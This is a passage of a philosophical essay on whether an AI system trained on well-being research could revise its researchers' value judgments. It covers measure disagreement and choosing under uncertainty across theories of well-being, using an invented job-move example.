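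Social experiments can also be hard to interpret. In 1988 Boyd suggested that the first socialist societies were only beginning to provide the data needed to judge what equality contributes to human life. Sixteen years later, Anderson used Communism in Eastern Europe as an example of people learning from experience that their deepest values were mistaken, since millions who had believed in it changed their minds after living under it. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because equality may be good for people even if those governments were not. But Boyd is right that such evidence takes time to arrive, and that people need other knowledge to interpret it.

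Railton's worry about power remains if an AI learns from science instead of public opinion. Boyd says that class interests, not facts, determined much of the research on intelligence, and that people used it in racist theories to justify the position of Black people in society. He argues that words like "intelligence" still referred to something real, so later researchers could correct the mistakes. But an AI trained on that research at the time would have learned the mistakes, and the authority of science would have made them look better founded than ordinary prejudice.

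### What a machine could revise

Diane learned about politics by being a politician. An AI that has never had a career or a divorce can only learn about them from people who have. This is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because Stewart's team also relied on what other people told them.

How a developer trains a system matters more. If the developer rewards it for raising users' satisfaction scores, the score defines success, and the system has no reason to treat anything as evidence against the score. The claim that the system can't revise the researchers' judgments is then close to true. If the system instead treats the score as one piece of evidence, alongside a user's health, her friendships and what she says a year later, it could notice when they conflict. It would still need some view about which of them to trust.

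A system can also revise its views too easily, like the models that followed fake papers about unicorn voices. If it does so whenever someone gives it a new paper, it has replaced the researchers' judgments with those of whoever supplied the latest one. To avoid this, it would need something like the discipline of Stewart's team, who examined the results they liked as strictly as those they disliked.

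Some revisions could come from reasoning rather than new data. Besser notes that Alexandrova leaves disagreements about values to politics once philosophy "gives out", and that some readers will think she does so too soon. A system that could reason well might find inconsistencies in a measure that the measure's designers had missed. But if it concluded that autonomy matters very little to people's well-being, its developers would want to know whether it had discovered something or made a mistake, and would have to judge its arguments partly by their own values.

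### Keeping every measure

A system might try to avoid choosing among the measures by keeping them all and acting only on findings that hold on every one. Alexandrova thinks the harm of unemployment may be such a finding, because the evidence suggests that unemployment hurts all aspects of a person's life. When the measures disagree, the system would report the disagreement and recommend nothing.

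This policy is sensible for an adviser, whose user can then decide for himself, but it doesn't work for a system that has to allocate something. If a charity has 100 places on a support programme and 300 applicants, some applicants will get places and others won't. The system could avoid ranking them by taking them in order of arrival, but this favours people who heard about the programme early, which no theory of well-being supports.

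The alternative is to act under uncertainty. The system gives each theory of well-being *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being true. It then works out how good an option *a* would be for the person according to each theory, *v*ᵢ(*a*), and chooses the option with the highest expected value:

*V*(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*a*)

In an invented example, a woman is deciding whether to move abroad for a better job. The system considers only two theories, and predicts these scores out of 10:

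| | Hedonic balance | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 5 |
| Move | 5 | 8 |

If the system gives each theory a probability of 50%, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth 6.5, so it recommends moving. If it gives hedonism more than 60%, it recommends staying. These probabilities act as weights, like the ones that caused trouble for the composite index, and no experiment supplies them. If the system sets them by counting how many papers use each measure, they will partly reflect what funders liked. If it asks philosophers or the public, they will again rest on opinion.

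The recommendation also depends on the units. Suppose the standard deviation across people is 1 for hedonic scores and 2 for life satisfaction. Measured in standard deviations, staying is better by 2 on hedonic balance, while moving is better by 1.5 on satisfaction. With the same 50% probabilities, the system now recommends staying. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss the same difficulty for moral theories that have no common unit, and favour rescaling them so that each has the same variance across the options. This gives the theories equal influence, which may be fair, but the theories themselves don't require it.

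Uncertainty still has advantages over a fixed index. An uncertain system allows for being wrong about what matters, and can change its probabilities when given a good argument. It can also detect when the answer depends on its assumptions. In the example, the choice of units changes the recommendation if the system gives hedonism a probability between about 43% and 60%. Within that range, it would do better to explain the disagreement to the woman and let her decide.

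### Whether the judgments are moral

Alexandrova says that the values in well-being science are mostly prudential, meaning they concern what is good for a person. Ethical and political values matter more in research on subjects such as involuntary unemployment, dignity at work or the legitimacy of governments. Two psychologists can agree that satisfaction is good for people while disagreeing about abortion, taxes and the punishment of criminals. A system that learned from their papers would inherit the view they share but not their disagreements. The complaint that the proposal just replaces the public's moral opinions with the researchers' is therefore mostly wrong.

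The worry that an AI would only inherit its researchers' judgments is partly right, because moral views can influence prudential ones. Anderson describes defenders of the traditional family who blame divorcing parents for selfishly neglecting their duties and also believe that the traditional family is best for children. A researcher who holds both views may look for the harm that divorce does and not for the good. A system trained on the results would learn that divorce harms children without learning why the researcher asked only about harm. Some measures include moral content openly, such as the Harvard scale's questions about character. Even a national average involves a moral choice, because it treats a gain for a contented person as equal to the same gain for someone in despair.

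The judgments are easier to correct to the extent that they are prudential rather than moral. If a system wrongly predicts that a man would benefit from a busier social life, he can try it and find out that he hates it. His experience is good evidence about what suits him, but weaker evidence about what he owes his neighbours. Anderson would add that emotional experiences such as guilt and sympathy can also teach people something about their duties. But people can feel guilty about a harmless act or feel no guilt after a cruel one, and it is harder to check whether their guilt is warranted than whether a bad job is making them miserable.

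Prudential judgments also settle much less. Suppose a mother would be happier if she divorced, but her children would probably be worse off for several years. A system that had learned from Stewart's team and every other researcher might predict how she and her children would each fare. To tell her what she *ought* to do, it would also need a view about how far she may put her own happiness ahead of theirs. Research on well-being doesn't include that view, so the system would have to get it from the developer's instructions, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or the moral opinions in its training text.
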